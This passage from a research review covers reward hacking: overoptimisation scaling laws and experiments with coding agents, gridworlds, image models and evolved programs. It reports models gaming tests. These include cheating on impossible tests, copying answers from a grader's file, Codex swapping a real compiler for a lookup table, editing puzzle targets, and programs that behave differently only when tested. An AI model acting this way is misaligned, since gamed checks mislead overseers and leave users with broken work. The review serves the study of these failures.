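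Wrong weights did harm in one of four cases, a substituted or missing consideration did harm in three of four, and a restricted scope did harm in the only case tested. This fits the recommender example, where doubling one weight did far less damage than leaving out two attributes. But nine cases are too few to establish a pattern. If the type of error made no difference, randomly shuffling the results between the first two groups would produce a split at least this favourable to wrong weights 24% of the time. The cases also share simulators, and a much larger error in a weight might have done more harm.

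The count for wrong weights also depends on how the experimenters strengthen the agent. The Riverraid proxy that underweights smooth movement did no harm as networks grew. But when Pan and colleagues trained an agent for longer on what seems to be the same proxy, true reward rose at first and then fell. Including that result would bring the count of harmful cases to two out of four for wrong weights and six out of nine overall.

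They strengthened agents in two other ways. In the traffic simulation, they let the agent set acceleration more precisely. In the COVID-19 simulation, they raised the rate of random testing, which gave the agent better information about infections. True reward fell in the traffic simulation and dropped slightly in the COVID-19 simulation, while proxy reward stayed about the same in both. If optimisation power means how far a process can raise the proxy reward, neither result shows what happens when optimisation power increases. These agents earned a similar proxy reward through behaviour that was worse for the designer, which can happen whenever a proxy gives the same score to outcomes with different true rewards.

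### Warning signs

The proxies often correlated well with the true reward on ordinary behaviour. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation over 30 runs, once with a barely trained agent and once with a fully trained one. Training lowered the correlation, but in most cases it stayed high even where reward hacking occurred. The exception was the average-speed proxy, where the correlation was negative. Correlation was still of some use in predicting hacking, since the most highly correlated pairs showed none and the negatively correlated pair showed the most.

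The researchers also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a trusted, usually smaller agent. In one traffic task, the trusted agent's network had a single layer of four units, so these agents are far from current systems. The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it rated a randomly chosen bad agent as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Each detector scored 88% or 89% on its best task, but below 60% on at least one of the five.

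An abrupt change with size makes it risky to predict a large agent's behaviour from a small one's. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a similar threshold in a coding environment, where visible hacking appeared only in larger models. But the jumps Pan and colleagues found are between separately trained agents, so a designer who could measure true reward in simulation would catch the car-stopping agent before putting it on a road. The jump is much more dangerous if nobody can measure true reward until the agent is in use.

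### A reward model in place of people

Pan and colleagues wrote the errors into their proxies by hand, but in the other influential experiment of 2022, by Gao and colleagues, the errors arose from training. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters replaced human judges and labelled the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

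One of Gao and colleagues' test questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, best-of-n selection against a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 candidates it picked an answer about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34, and with 30,000 it picked one about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. A single question need not follow the average curve. This one also shows the limits of the gold model, which scored the pothole answer above "A sponge". Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any gap between the gold model's labels and what people want.

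Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises and then falls. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original model. Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gain in gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − bd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b ln d)

The values of a and b differ between methods and proxies. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how quickly overoptimisation reduces that gain.

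The best-of-n curve has slope a − 2bd, so it peaks at d = a/2b, where the gain is a²/4b. (A caption in the paper mistakenly gives a/2b, the peak's position, as the maximum score.) The gain returns to zero at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. The reinforcement learning curve has slope a − b − b ln d. It peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where the gain is b·e^(a/b − 1), and returns to zero at d = e^(a/b), where the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

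With best-of-n, a designer can sometimes go far past the best number of candidates before the result is worse than with no selection. If the curve peaks at 6.25 nats, the best result comes from about 1,400 candidates, and it would take 25 nats, or about 200 billion candidates, to do worse than no selection. A poorer proxy would have an earlier peak and a much smaller margin.

Both formulas eventually fall without limit, but nobody has observed this. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000 well. This is good evidence for the formula up to about 10 nats. They chose the reinforcement learning formula because it fitted and extrapolated better than the alternatives they tried, but it probably fails near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*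 (Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best-of-n curve has at most one turning point under certain conditions. Its analysis also allows for curves without a peak.

The gold score starts to fall later when the proxy is better. In reinforcement learning, a was nearly constant across proxies of different sizes, while b was smaller for larger proxies. If a/b starts at 2, cutting b by a third moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 7.4 and raises it by 81%. More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons; below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference.

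Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the language model reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but the gold score at that divergence stayed the same. The penalty therefore acted like stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

They also calculated the effect of regularly training a new reward model on fresh labels. If designers split the total distance d equally over k rounds and the coefficients never change, the gold score gains an extra b·d·ln k. Doubling the number of rounds always adds the same amount, so going from 10 rounds to 20 helps no more than going from one to two. They didn't test this prediction, but Wang and colleagues describe later work in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimisation, with diminishing gains.

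### What newer experiments add to the curves

The downturn can occur without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation trains a language model directly on people's choices between answers. Wang and colleagues report that this method and similar ones also degrade at high KL divergence.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model design with newer and larger models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, their proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion, and they selected from up to 8,192 candidates. They wanted to know how the peak depends on M, the number of comparisons. Gao and colleagues had varied M without finding a simple rule.

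They prove an upper limit for a simplified case in which the true rewards of answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. If the optimised model is K nats from the original, its average gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 × the smaller of K and ln(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a new prompt. Further optimisation is pointless once K exceeds the second quantity, because the comparisons contain no more information about which answers are good. If p is 1%, the limit is about 2.6 nats for 600 comparisons and 8.7 nats for 300,000. The limit explains why the gain stops growing but not why true reward would fall, which takes errors that steer the system towards worse answers.

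In the experiments, the peak gold score rose roughly in line with √(ln M). With the smallest proxy, ln M fitted almost as well, so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for this particular formula. If the formula holds, the score rises as much between 300,000 and about 1.2 billion comparisons as it does between 600 and 300,000. The trend held when random noise reversed a third of the labels. But Aouad and colleagues used no human judgements, and they selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a language model against the proxies.

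*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) seems to contradict them, because it claims to disprove that reward grows with the square root of KL divergence. By its own formula, the greatest possible gain is the penalty coefficient λ times the sum of the KL divergences from the original model to the optimised one and back. For normally distributed rewards, each divergence is σ²/(2λ²), so the gain is σ²/λ, which equals σ√(2KL). The square-root rule therefore holds for normally distributed rewards but can fail for other distributions.

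The evidence on whether the size of the optimised model matters has become more mixed. The two sizes that Gao and colleagues compared reached their peak gold scores at almost the same KL divergence. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supports their view that a larger model doesn't exploit its reward more. It trained models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on medical questions, and a weak AI checker gave credit for each criterion it judged an answer to have met. Larger models earned higher scores from a stronger panel of judges. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points at every size.

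*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compared models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, with another language model as the judge, and found that larger models peaked earlier when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The 8-billion-parameter model reached the highest peak but began to decline around training step 130. The 4-billion-parameter model peaked around step 320, and the two smallest near the end of the recorded run. Using one stopping time for every size would therefore overoptimise the largest model. This doesn't directly contradict Gao and colleagues, who measured the peak by KL divergence rather than training step, because a larger model may change more at each step.

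KL divergence may not be comparable between model sizes either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) studied a training method that rewards varied output instead of applying the usual KL penalty. A model with 2.8 billion parameters was severely overoptimised, while models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion had not collapsed at similar KL values.

### Language models in gridworlds

Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned the AI Safety Gridworlds into text so that language models could act in them. They trained models of 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters on an observed reward, while a hidden reward measured what the designer wanted. Before training, all four models scored near the bottom of the range, with no comparable gap between the two rewards.

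In one gridworld, the shortest path crosses a tile that the designer never wants the agent to use, but the observed reward penalises crossing it only when a supervisor is present. After training, the two smallest models had hidden rewards near zero and much higher observed rewards. At 7 billion parameters, two of the three runs reached a hidden reward of about 10 and an observed reward of about 25. At 14 billion, the figures were about 25 and 40. Çağatan and Zhao say that the gap narrows at 14 billion, although these rounded figures give a gap of 15 points at both sizes.

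They emphasise that training opened this gap and that increasing model size didn't close it. But the hidden reward also rose with size, and even the smallest models apparently ended with a higher hidden reward than they started with. This result supports the inflation claim but not the reversal claim.

Another gridworld is a boat race in which the agent earns reward for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction, but the designer wants it to complete laps. Models of every size learned to shuttle back and forth over a single arrow. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near zero. Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, arguing that the models find a nearby reward so quickly that they never try a lap.

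I think the reward itself explains more of this result than exploration does. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, completed laps without training in the gridworld. Its average hidden reward was 48, but its observed reward was only 24. If the training runs used episodes of the same length, laps earned barely more observed reward than the loop, so even with perfect exploration, the agent would have gained little by switching to laps. Exploration can't be the whole explanation in the supervisor gridworld either, because the forbidden shortcut earns more when nobody is watching. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut there but didn't prevent it.

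A model can also earn a high hidden reward by accident. In a test of whether an agent lets people interrupt it, the same Qwen model scored close to the maximum because it mistook the interruption tile for an object to collect. It walked onto the tile, the environment shut it down, and it concluded that it had picked the object up. The hidden reward measures behaviour, so a high score doesn't establish that a model understood what the designer wanted.

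These experiments are small. Çağatan and Zhao stopped the 14-billion-parameter runs in both gridworlds before training had converged because they lacked the money to continue. In a third gridworld, where the observed and hidden rewards are the same, one run at that size learned to reach the goal while others headed for the water. Differences between runs can therefore be as large as the apparent effect of model size.

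### Models that read images

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, give the clearest evidence that larger models can hack a fixed reward less than smaller ones. They trained four models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. The crudest reward scored only the form of the output and strongly favoured refusals. A better one also compared the answer with keywords from a reference answer. A third added a keyword check for details of the image. A 235-billion-parameter model judged the results.

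| Parameters | Hacking, crudest reward | Hacking, with reference answers | Hacking, with image keywords too | Outputs worse than before training, with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% | 40.0% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% | 35.3% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 41.7% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% | 26.4% |

Larger models hacked less under all three rewards, the opposite of the highway junction result. But the crudest reward still harmed the 32-billion-parameter model. The judge rated 54.9% of its outputs worse than those from before reinforcement learning, and average quality fell by 0.64 points on a ten-point scale. When the reward included reference answers, average quality rose at every model size, by 0.21 points even for the smallest. Correcting the reward therefore improved average quality more than making the model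 16 times larger did. Part of the harm to the 32-billion-parameter model may arise because a larger model starts with better answers, so their quality has further to fall.

The third reward has more information than the second but produces more hacking at every size. A model can earn the extra credit by naming objects without relating them to the image. On a separate task with charts, Yao and colleagues used an AI judge instead of keywords to check the evidence, and hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They attribute the drop to the better checker, which is plausible, but the task also changed.

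All these percentages depend on a judge model from the same family as the models it assessed, and no human judges took part at this scale. The judge may share those models' blind spots, in which case the true rates of hacking would be higher.

Whether larger models hack less also depends on the training method. In a stress test, Yao and colleagues gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and took away 1 point for anything else, then compared three reinforcement learning algorithms on models of 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters. With DAPO, hacking fell from 67.2% in the smallest model to 45.5% in the largest. With RLOO it stayed at 67% to 68%, and with GRPO at 48% to 53%. In the smallest model, the two algorithms that raised the same flawed reward faster than GRPO also produced more hacking.

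## Experiments with coding agents

Researchers can check whether a program produces the right output, so they can measure the true objective in code without depending entirely on an AI judge. They test *coding agents*, language models that write, run and revise code with little supervision. Agents produce more code than anyone can read, so developers often rely on automated tests. The tests that an agent can see and rerun act as the proxy reward, while tests it never sees approximate the true objective, a program that meets the full specification. A developer who looks only at the visible tests makes the hidden assumption that a program passing them will also work in other situations.

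### Thirty programs with two sets of tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build 30 of the 31 pieces of software on their full list from scratch. In the reference versions, the smallest, a parser for the JSON data format, has about 1,500 lines of code, and the largest, an operating system kernel, has about 110,000. Each agent received a written specification and a set of visible tests, and revised its program over a fixed number of steps.

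The visible tests check one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine features. For a database, separate visible tests cover joining tables, grouping rows and filtering groups, and a held-out test might use all three in one query. The specification requires such combinations, so a program that follows it should pass both sets. The *gap* is the percentage of visible tests passed minus the percentage of held-out tests passed.

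Across about 2,000 runs, every model reached near-perfect visible scores, but held-out scores varied widely. The gap between visible and held-out scores tended to be larger for larger programs. Its 90th percentile rose by 27 points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference code. The worst gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for programs over 25,000. Code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

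Code size does not measure optimisation power, and the visible tests covered large programs more thinly. The small programs averaged 5,100 lines and 53 visible tests, or about ten tests per thousand lines, while the large ones averaged 45,600 lines and 54 tests, or about one per thousand. The trend may therefore arise because a fixed number of tests misses more of a larger program, even if the agents exploit the tests no harder.

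### More able models and longer searches

Zhao and colleagues also report how the gap changed with two kinds of strength:

| | Higher general ability | More search steps |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Different models, ranked by MMLU, a test of general knowledge | The same runs at successive steps |
| Effect on the gap | Smaller, but never zero | Stayed open, and the worst cases often grew |
| Main limitation | The models also differ in developer and training | A gap can grow while the program improves |

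Every model scored close to 100% on the visible tests, so the gap was roughly 100 points minus the held-out score. The smaller gap for better models therefore means only that their programs pass more of the held-out tests. It doesn't show whether this is because they understand what the user wants or because they are better programmers.

The gap between the visible and held-out scores can widen with more steps even as the program improves. If the visible score rises from 60% to 100% and the held-out score from 50% to 70%, the gap triples from 10 to 30 percentage points. That would support the inflation claim but not the reversal claim.

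An earlier study by the same researchers, included as an appendix, gives a clearer figure for search. Agents had to speed up 43 *kernels*, small programs that run on graphics processors. The proxy reward was a kernel's speed when run alone, and the true objective was the speed of training a whole model that used it. The share of tasks with a proxy improvement exceeded the share with a true improvement by 26 percentage points after 10 steps and by 58 points after 100. Some of the kernels that improved only on the proxy may have been real speedups to a part that hardly affected total training time.

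The main study compared three outer search programs, which decided which version of the code the agent should work on next. AIDE explores several branches, Autoresearch revises a single sequence of versions and keeps the best so far, and Linear keeps revising and returns the last version. With Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, AIDE produced the highest held-out score and Autoresearch produced the largest gap. With OpenCode, an open-source agent, AIDE produced the largest gap. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three programs.

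All four researchers work at Weco AI, which makes AIDE, and three of them co-wrote *AIDE* (2025), the paper that introduced it. Their results don't consistently favour their product, and the most striking failure they describe happened while AIDE was running the search.

### The compiler that looked up its answers

One task was to build a compiler, which translates programs written in C into instructions a machine can run. In one run, Codex first wrote a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines. It passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

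Codex later wrote a 2,900-line replacement that compiled nothing. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, a standard compiler, and stored their outputs in a table. Given one of these programs, the replacement looked up the stored output and produced code that printed it. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

AIDE scores every candidate on the visible tests and returns the one with the highest score, so it chose the table over the real compiler. The held-out score fell from 43% to zero, as the reversal claim predicts. With fewer steps, the search could have stopped at the real compiler. As in Gans's three-answer example, the reward function stayed the same, and further search found an option whose reward was far too high.

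Longer exploration can also give a model time to discover an exploit for itself. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), three models played ten games of the word puzzle Wordle in a row and remembered earlier games. The environment contained an exploit that revealed the solution. The models often needed several games to find the exploit, and after using it once they almost always used it again. Two other models never used it.

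### Exploitation or inability

Zhao and colleagues treat any positive gap as reward hacking, but when they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits like the lookup table. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but not together, a mistake that an honest programmer of limited skill could make. In one database, the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that the code for joining tables had created. The program passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones.

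This failure still fits the broad definition of reward hacking, but it's weak evidence that the agent was exploiting the tests. Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Countdown-Code* that ordinary bugs also produce programs that pass visible tests and fail hidden ones. They contrast a program that uses a sensible general method but omits a boundary condition with one that returns 6 whenever its input is the list 1, 2, 3 from the visible test. They count only the second as hacking.

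The gap can also come from the tests themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler under human supervision, using a standard suite of more than 900 test programs. When Zhao and colleagues tried this compiler on their own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the held-out ones. It failed nearly always by accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three arguments to a function that takes two. The suite used in its development contained only valid programs, so the proxy reward never required the compiler to reject invalid ones. The held-out score also overstates how well the compiler does on unfamiliar tests, because 150 of the 299 held-out tests came from that same suite. If the compiler passed all of those, it passed only about 66% of the rest.

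If agents could combine features and lacked only the incentive, visible tests of combinations should close the gap. When Zhao and colleagues added such tests, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, rose by 25 points on the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. They conclude that more tests help an agent that has the ability but lacks the signal, and can backfire when the combinations are hard to build. The database result is uncertain because that task has only 11 held-out tests. Each is worth about 9 points, so the 26-point improvement could come from about three tests.

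### Tests that only a cheat can pass

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by changing tests to contradict the written specification and telling models to follow the specification. For example, a function should return 2 according to the specification, but a test requires 3. A model that passes must have cheated, since lack of skill cannot explain a pass.

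On bug-fixing tasks from real software projects, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, which performed best on the original tasks, cheated on 76% of the versions with one altered test value. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Letting models resubmit after a failed test raised the average cheating rate from 33% to 38%. The wording of the instructions had a much larger effect. On a set of simpler programming problems, telling GPT-5 to stop and report faulty tests cut its cheating from 92% to 1%.

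Newer models don't follow a steady trend either. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, used AI judges to audit successful runs on SWE-Bench Pro, another set of software repair tasks. They counted a violation only if the record showed that the agent had knowingly exploited the evaluation. Among the tasks that each developer's models had passed, the share with a violation rose steeply and then collapsed:

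| Developer | Earlier model | Highest rate | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 24% (Opus 4.7) | 73% (Fable 5) | 11% (Fable 5.1) |
| OpenAI | 2% (GPT-5.1) | 68% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 0% (GPT-6 Astra) |

In many of the violations, the model found the reference solution in a project's version history. Luo and colleagues call their comparisons descriptive because the models did not all have the same access to that history and to the network. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of the fall in Anthropic's violation rate, since Fable 5 still had a rate of 67% on the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 passed. If ability rose throughout, it can't explain both the rise and the fall, so either training or the test conditions must have changed too.

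The same model can also behave very differently in different settings. Opus 4.7 had a 24% violation rate on SWE-Bench Pro, but when *SWE-Marathon* (2026) gave agents extremely long software tasks, it submitted work containing an exploit in only 0.5% of runs. The two studies count violations differently, but that is unlikely to explain an almost fifty-fold difference. On the same long tasks, GPT-5.5 submitted exploits in 26% of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 22%. The benchmark's defences caught every exploit, so none earned any reward.

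### Training on a reward that can be hacked

The models in these comparisons were already trained, so the visible tests could affect which program they submitted but not their general habits. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) looked for the effects of training. It gave 13 models multi-step tasks, such as cleaning data and searching logs, and recorded whether they took forbidden shortcuts. In one task, OpenAI's o3 had to find certain entries in a 50-megabyte log, which takes about eight steps. o3 instead found the grader's file of precomputed answers and copied them in two steps.

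The main comparison is between two models that DeepSeek trained from the same base model. DeepSeek-V3, trained mainly on worked examples, used exploits in 0.6% of runs. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, trained by reinforcement learning, used them in 13.9%. R1-Zero had the higher rate in all four families of tasks.

Thaman calls this an observational comparison, because the two models differ in all their further training. V3 had already been trained on worked examples, which may have suppressed exploits that the base model would have used. Reinforcement learning doesn't always lead to hacking, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were trained partly with it and had exploit rates of zero on the standard tasks. The small rates are also hard to reconcile with the sample sizes. V3's reported rate in one family is 0.4%, but a single exploit within a family should amount to more than 1%, because each model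 attempted 10 instances of each six-step family, plus 35 chains of linked tasks.

R1-Zero completed 81.2% of tasks correctly and V3 completed 77.8%, so the comparison does not show that true performance fell. A run could count as both correct and an exploit, for example when a model copied the right answers from the grader's file.

Every model used exploits more often on harder versions of the tasks, where the exploits were the same but honest solutions took about twice as many steps. R1-Zero's exploit rate rose to 22.3% and Sonnet 4.5's to 1.8%. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that attempts to cheat are rare on easy problems and that more models make them on harder ones. When Thaman restricted file access and strengthened the checks, the average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, with almost no loss of correct work.

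### A few bad examples

Khalifa and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment with a number puzzle. Models had to combine numbers such as 6, 83, 96 and 10 to reach a target such as 57. They received one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and could edit both. The proxy reward was for passing the test, and the true reward was for solving the original puzzle. One model couldn't reach 57, so it changed the target to 175, which it could reach.

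Eight models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, were trained by reinforcement learning on the proxy. Only two learned to cheat. The other six got better at the puzzle, even though they could have earned the same reward by editing the test.

The researchers then trained the models that hadn't learned to cheat on about 15,600 solutions from a stronger model, o4-mini, before applying reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the test, and about 1.2% of these were cheats. After reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of puzzles, and its true reward fell. Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, still didn't learn to cheat. When the researchers repeated Qwen2.5-7B's training without the cheating examples, cheating stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of puzzles.

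Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, which helps explain why a few examples were enough to matter. The model made eight attempts at each puzzle, and training made the higher-scoring attempts more likely. If each attempt has a 1.2% chance of being a cheat, about 9% of puzzles will have at least one. On a puzzle that the model can't solve honestly, only a cheat earns the reward. Training then makes cheating more common, so later attempts include more cheats to reward.

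The cheating carried over to other tasks. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, one model originally cheated in 4% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. After both stages of training on the number puzzle, it cheated in 41%. This figure depends on the judgements of an AI monitor, which had moderate to substantial agreement with human judges.

### Learning to predict the tests

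*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* examines what a model learns before it starts to hack. The researchers trained models on programming contest problems with a test system that had three loopholes. One let a program pass by returning an object that counts as equal to any answer. During training, the 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the tests with loopholes rose to 86%. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%.

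At intervals, the researchers asked the model whether a given program solved the problem, whether a limited set of tests would accept it, and what loophole might let a wrong program pass. Two other language models scored the answers. Scores crossed the researchers' threshold at around step 27 for correctness, step 47 for predicting the tests and step 103 for explaining loopholes. Sustained hacking began at around step 164. Versions of the model that answered all three questions well but hacked less than 5% of the time were hacking 37% of the time 20 steps later.

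Only the larger models acquired this ability to model the evaluator:

| Parameters | Share of hacks for which the model answered all three questions well | Hacking rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 10% | 8% |
| 7 billion | 62% | 48% |
| 14 billion | 78% | 65% |

Results from three model sizes can't show where the threshold lies, or whether hacking depends on modelling the tests or just on better programming. Understanding a loophole also doesn't determine how often a model uses it. An instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had the highest score for understanding, 82%, but hacked no more often than the 7-billion-parameter model in the table.

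Switching to the true reward partway through training reduced the 14-billion-parameter model's hacking from 40% to 3%, but its score for understanding loopholes barely changed. After the flawed reward was restored, sustained hacking returned within 22 steps.

### Ability, search and reward training

Reward training has the strongest link to more hacking. In the puzzle and contest experiments, training on a flawed reward lowered the true reward in some models, and correcting the reward or the examples prevented or stopped most of the hacking. But six of the eight puzzle models didn't learn to hack from reward training alone, so the effect of reward training depends on whether the model already tries the exploit or can work it out.

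Hacking also increased with more search, but the evidence for this is weaker. Extra steps widened the gap between proxy and true success on the kernel tasks, and extra submissions raised the cheating rate by five percentage points. The compiler result is a clear case of reversal, but it comes from a single run.

More capable models hacked less on the 30 software tasks and more on the impossible tests and contest problems. One explanation that fits these results is that ability makes both honest work and exploits easier, so its net effect depends on whether weaker models struggled more with the honest work or the exploit. On the 30 software tasks, even the weaker models could pass the visible tests, so extra skill went mainly into building better programs. In the contest experiment, the smallest model rarely managed the exploit. The explanation also fits Yao and colleagues' image models, since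 even the smallest could earn reward by refusing to answer, and the larger ones hacked less.

Thaman's results support part of this explanation. Exploit rates rose when he made the honest work harder and left the exploits unchanged, and they fell when he made the exploits harder to carry out. But his models differed in training as well as ability, so his results don't show how ability alone affects exploit rates. If the explanation is right, a developer can't assume that a better model will hack less in practice, because people tend to give better models harder work. Sonnet 4.5 used no exploits on the standard tasks and a few on the harder ones.

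## Recorded cases of misspecified rewards

In most of these experiments, researchers were looking for reward hacking, and they often wrote the flaw into the reward themselves. The best-known recorded cases happened to people who just wanted a task done, so they show which assumptions designers overlook. Few reports of these cases compare a stronger search with a weaker one, so readers have to use other details, such as how soon the exploit appeared, to judge whether a weaker search would have missed it.

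### A boat and a brick

In CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, players score points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives no direct reward for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that researchers trained on the game's score, assuming that a high score would mean a well-run race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

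OpenAI describes only this one agent, so nobody knows whether a weaker one would have finished the race. Circling scored well only if the boat returned just as the targets reappeared, which takes some skill. A stronger agent would have had no incentive to leave the lagoon, because circling there scored higher than completing the course in the normal way could.

In the other famous case, a simulated robot arm was meant to put a red Lego brick on top of a blue one. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues explain in *Specification gaming* (2020) that the reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face. The agent turned the brick upside down, which raised the bottom face without stacking it. They conclude more generally that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss.

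The original report, *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017), shows that the brick is a poor example of that lesson. The arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone, because random movements almost never produced a stack. Popov and colleagues therefore added smaller rewards for intermediate steps, including 0.25 for raising the brick at least 3 centimetres above the table, which they noted was "only possible if the arm is holding the brick". They had stated the assumption, but it was false because they had calculated the reward from the wrong point on the brick.

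The flawed reward was thus a way to compensate for a search that was too weak. Flipping a brick is also much easier than picking it up and stacking it, so a weaker search would have been more likely to end with flipping. If the reward for stacking was also available, flipping was a poor strategy. An attempt lasted 150 steps, so flipping could earn at most 37.5, while policies that reliably stacked the bricks earned more than 100.

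Popov and colleagues describe another failure in which the agent held on to the brick because letting go would end the grasping reward before the stacking reward began. An optimiser that looked further ahead would have released the brick despite the brief loss of reward. They later made stacking easier to find by starting each attempt partway through a successful run. The reward for stacking was then enough without the flawed intermediate rewards. The finished policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

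### Evolved creatures and programs

An evolutionary algorithm makes copies of candidate designs with random changes, keeps the copies that score highest, and repeats the process over many generations. It has no understanding of the task, so any failure comes from search alone. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected accounts of such failures, mostly from the researchers who had run the experiments. Four of them are:

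| Stated reward | Unstated assumption | What the search found | How hard it was to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simulated creature's average speed over the ground in ten seconds | Fast creatures will walk or crawl | Tall, rigid creatures that fell over | Simpler than walking |
| Tests that a repaired sorting program's output is in order | The output will contain the numbers | A program that always returned an empty list | Easier than repairing the program |
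| Low stress on an aircraft as a cable stops it | The simulator can represent any force | Forces so large that the calculation rolled over to zero | Appeared almost immediately |
| The score in the Atari game Q*bert | Points come from progress through the levels | Moves that kept the game on one level while points poured in | Previously unknown, after decades of play |

A weak search would probably have been enough in the first three cases. Lehman and colleagues say that exploiting a loophole is often simpler than doing what the designer wanted. The Q*bert exploit raised the record score from about 24,000 to nearly a million, so earlier game-playing programs had evidently missed it. But a simple version of a decades-old algorithm found it, and that algorithm may have searched differently from other programs rather than harder.

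Two other cases give better evidence that a longer search can break an assumption that a shorter one leaves intact. In a program-repair experiment, the reward measured how closely a candidate's output matched the correct output stored in text files. After several generations, one candidate deleted the files. The scoring program gave full marks when the files were missing, so every other candidate got a perfect score. This flaw would not have shown up in a run that stopped a few generations earlier.

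The other case comes from Charles Ofria, who studied self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy faster. He tested every mutant in isolation and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The copying rate stayed flat for a while, then began to rise. The test always used the same inputs, and the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria made the inputs random, but some programs then evolved to copy faster only some of the time, so they could pass the test by chance and speed up afterwards. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent, outside the test.

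Ofria's hidden assumption was that a program would behave in the test as it did elsewhere. His test removed fast copiers only if they copied quickly during the test, so those that were fast only outside it survived, without needing to understand that they were being tested.

These cases also count against the description, in Wang and colleagues' survey of reward hacking in large models, of exploitation as escalating with capability, from padding answers with superficial features to tampering with the tests and files that produce the score. The program that deleted the target files is at the top of that scale, but the algorithm that produced it had almost no capability in the ordinary sense. It needed only permission to delete the files and enough random variation to produce a program that did so.

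Some unexpected solutions were useful. One team wanted a six-legged robot to have many different ways of walking in case it was damaged, so it searched for the fastest gait for every combination of how often each foot touched the ground. The search found a way to walk with no foot ever touching the ground, which the researchers had thought impossible. The robot lay on its back and walked on its elbows, which gave the team another usable gait. Krakovna and colleagues concede that there is no objective way to separate good surprises from bad ones.

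### A circuit that became a radio

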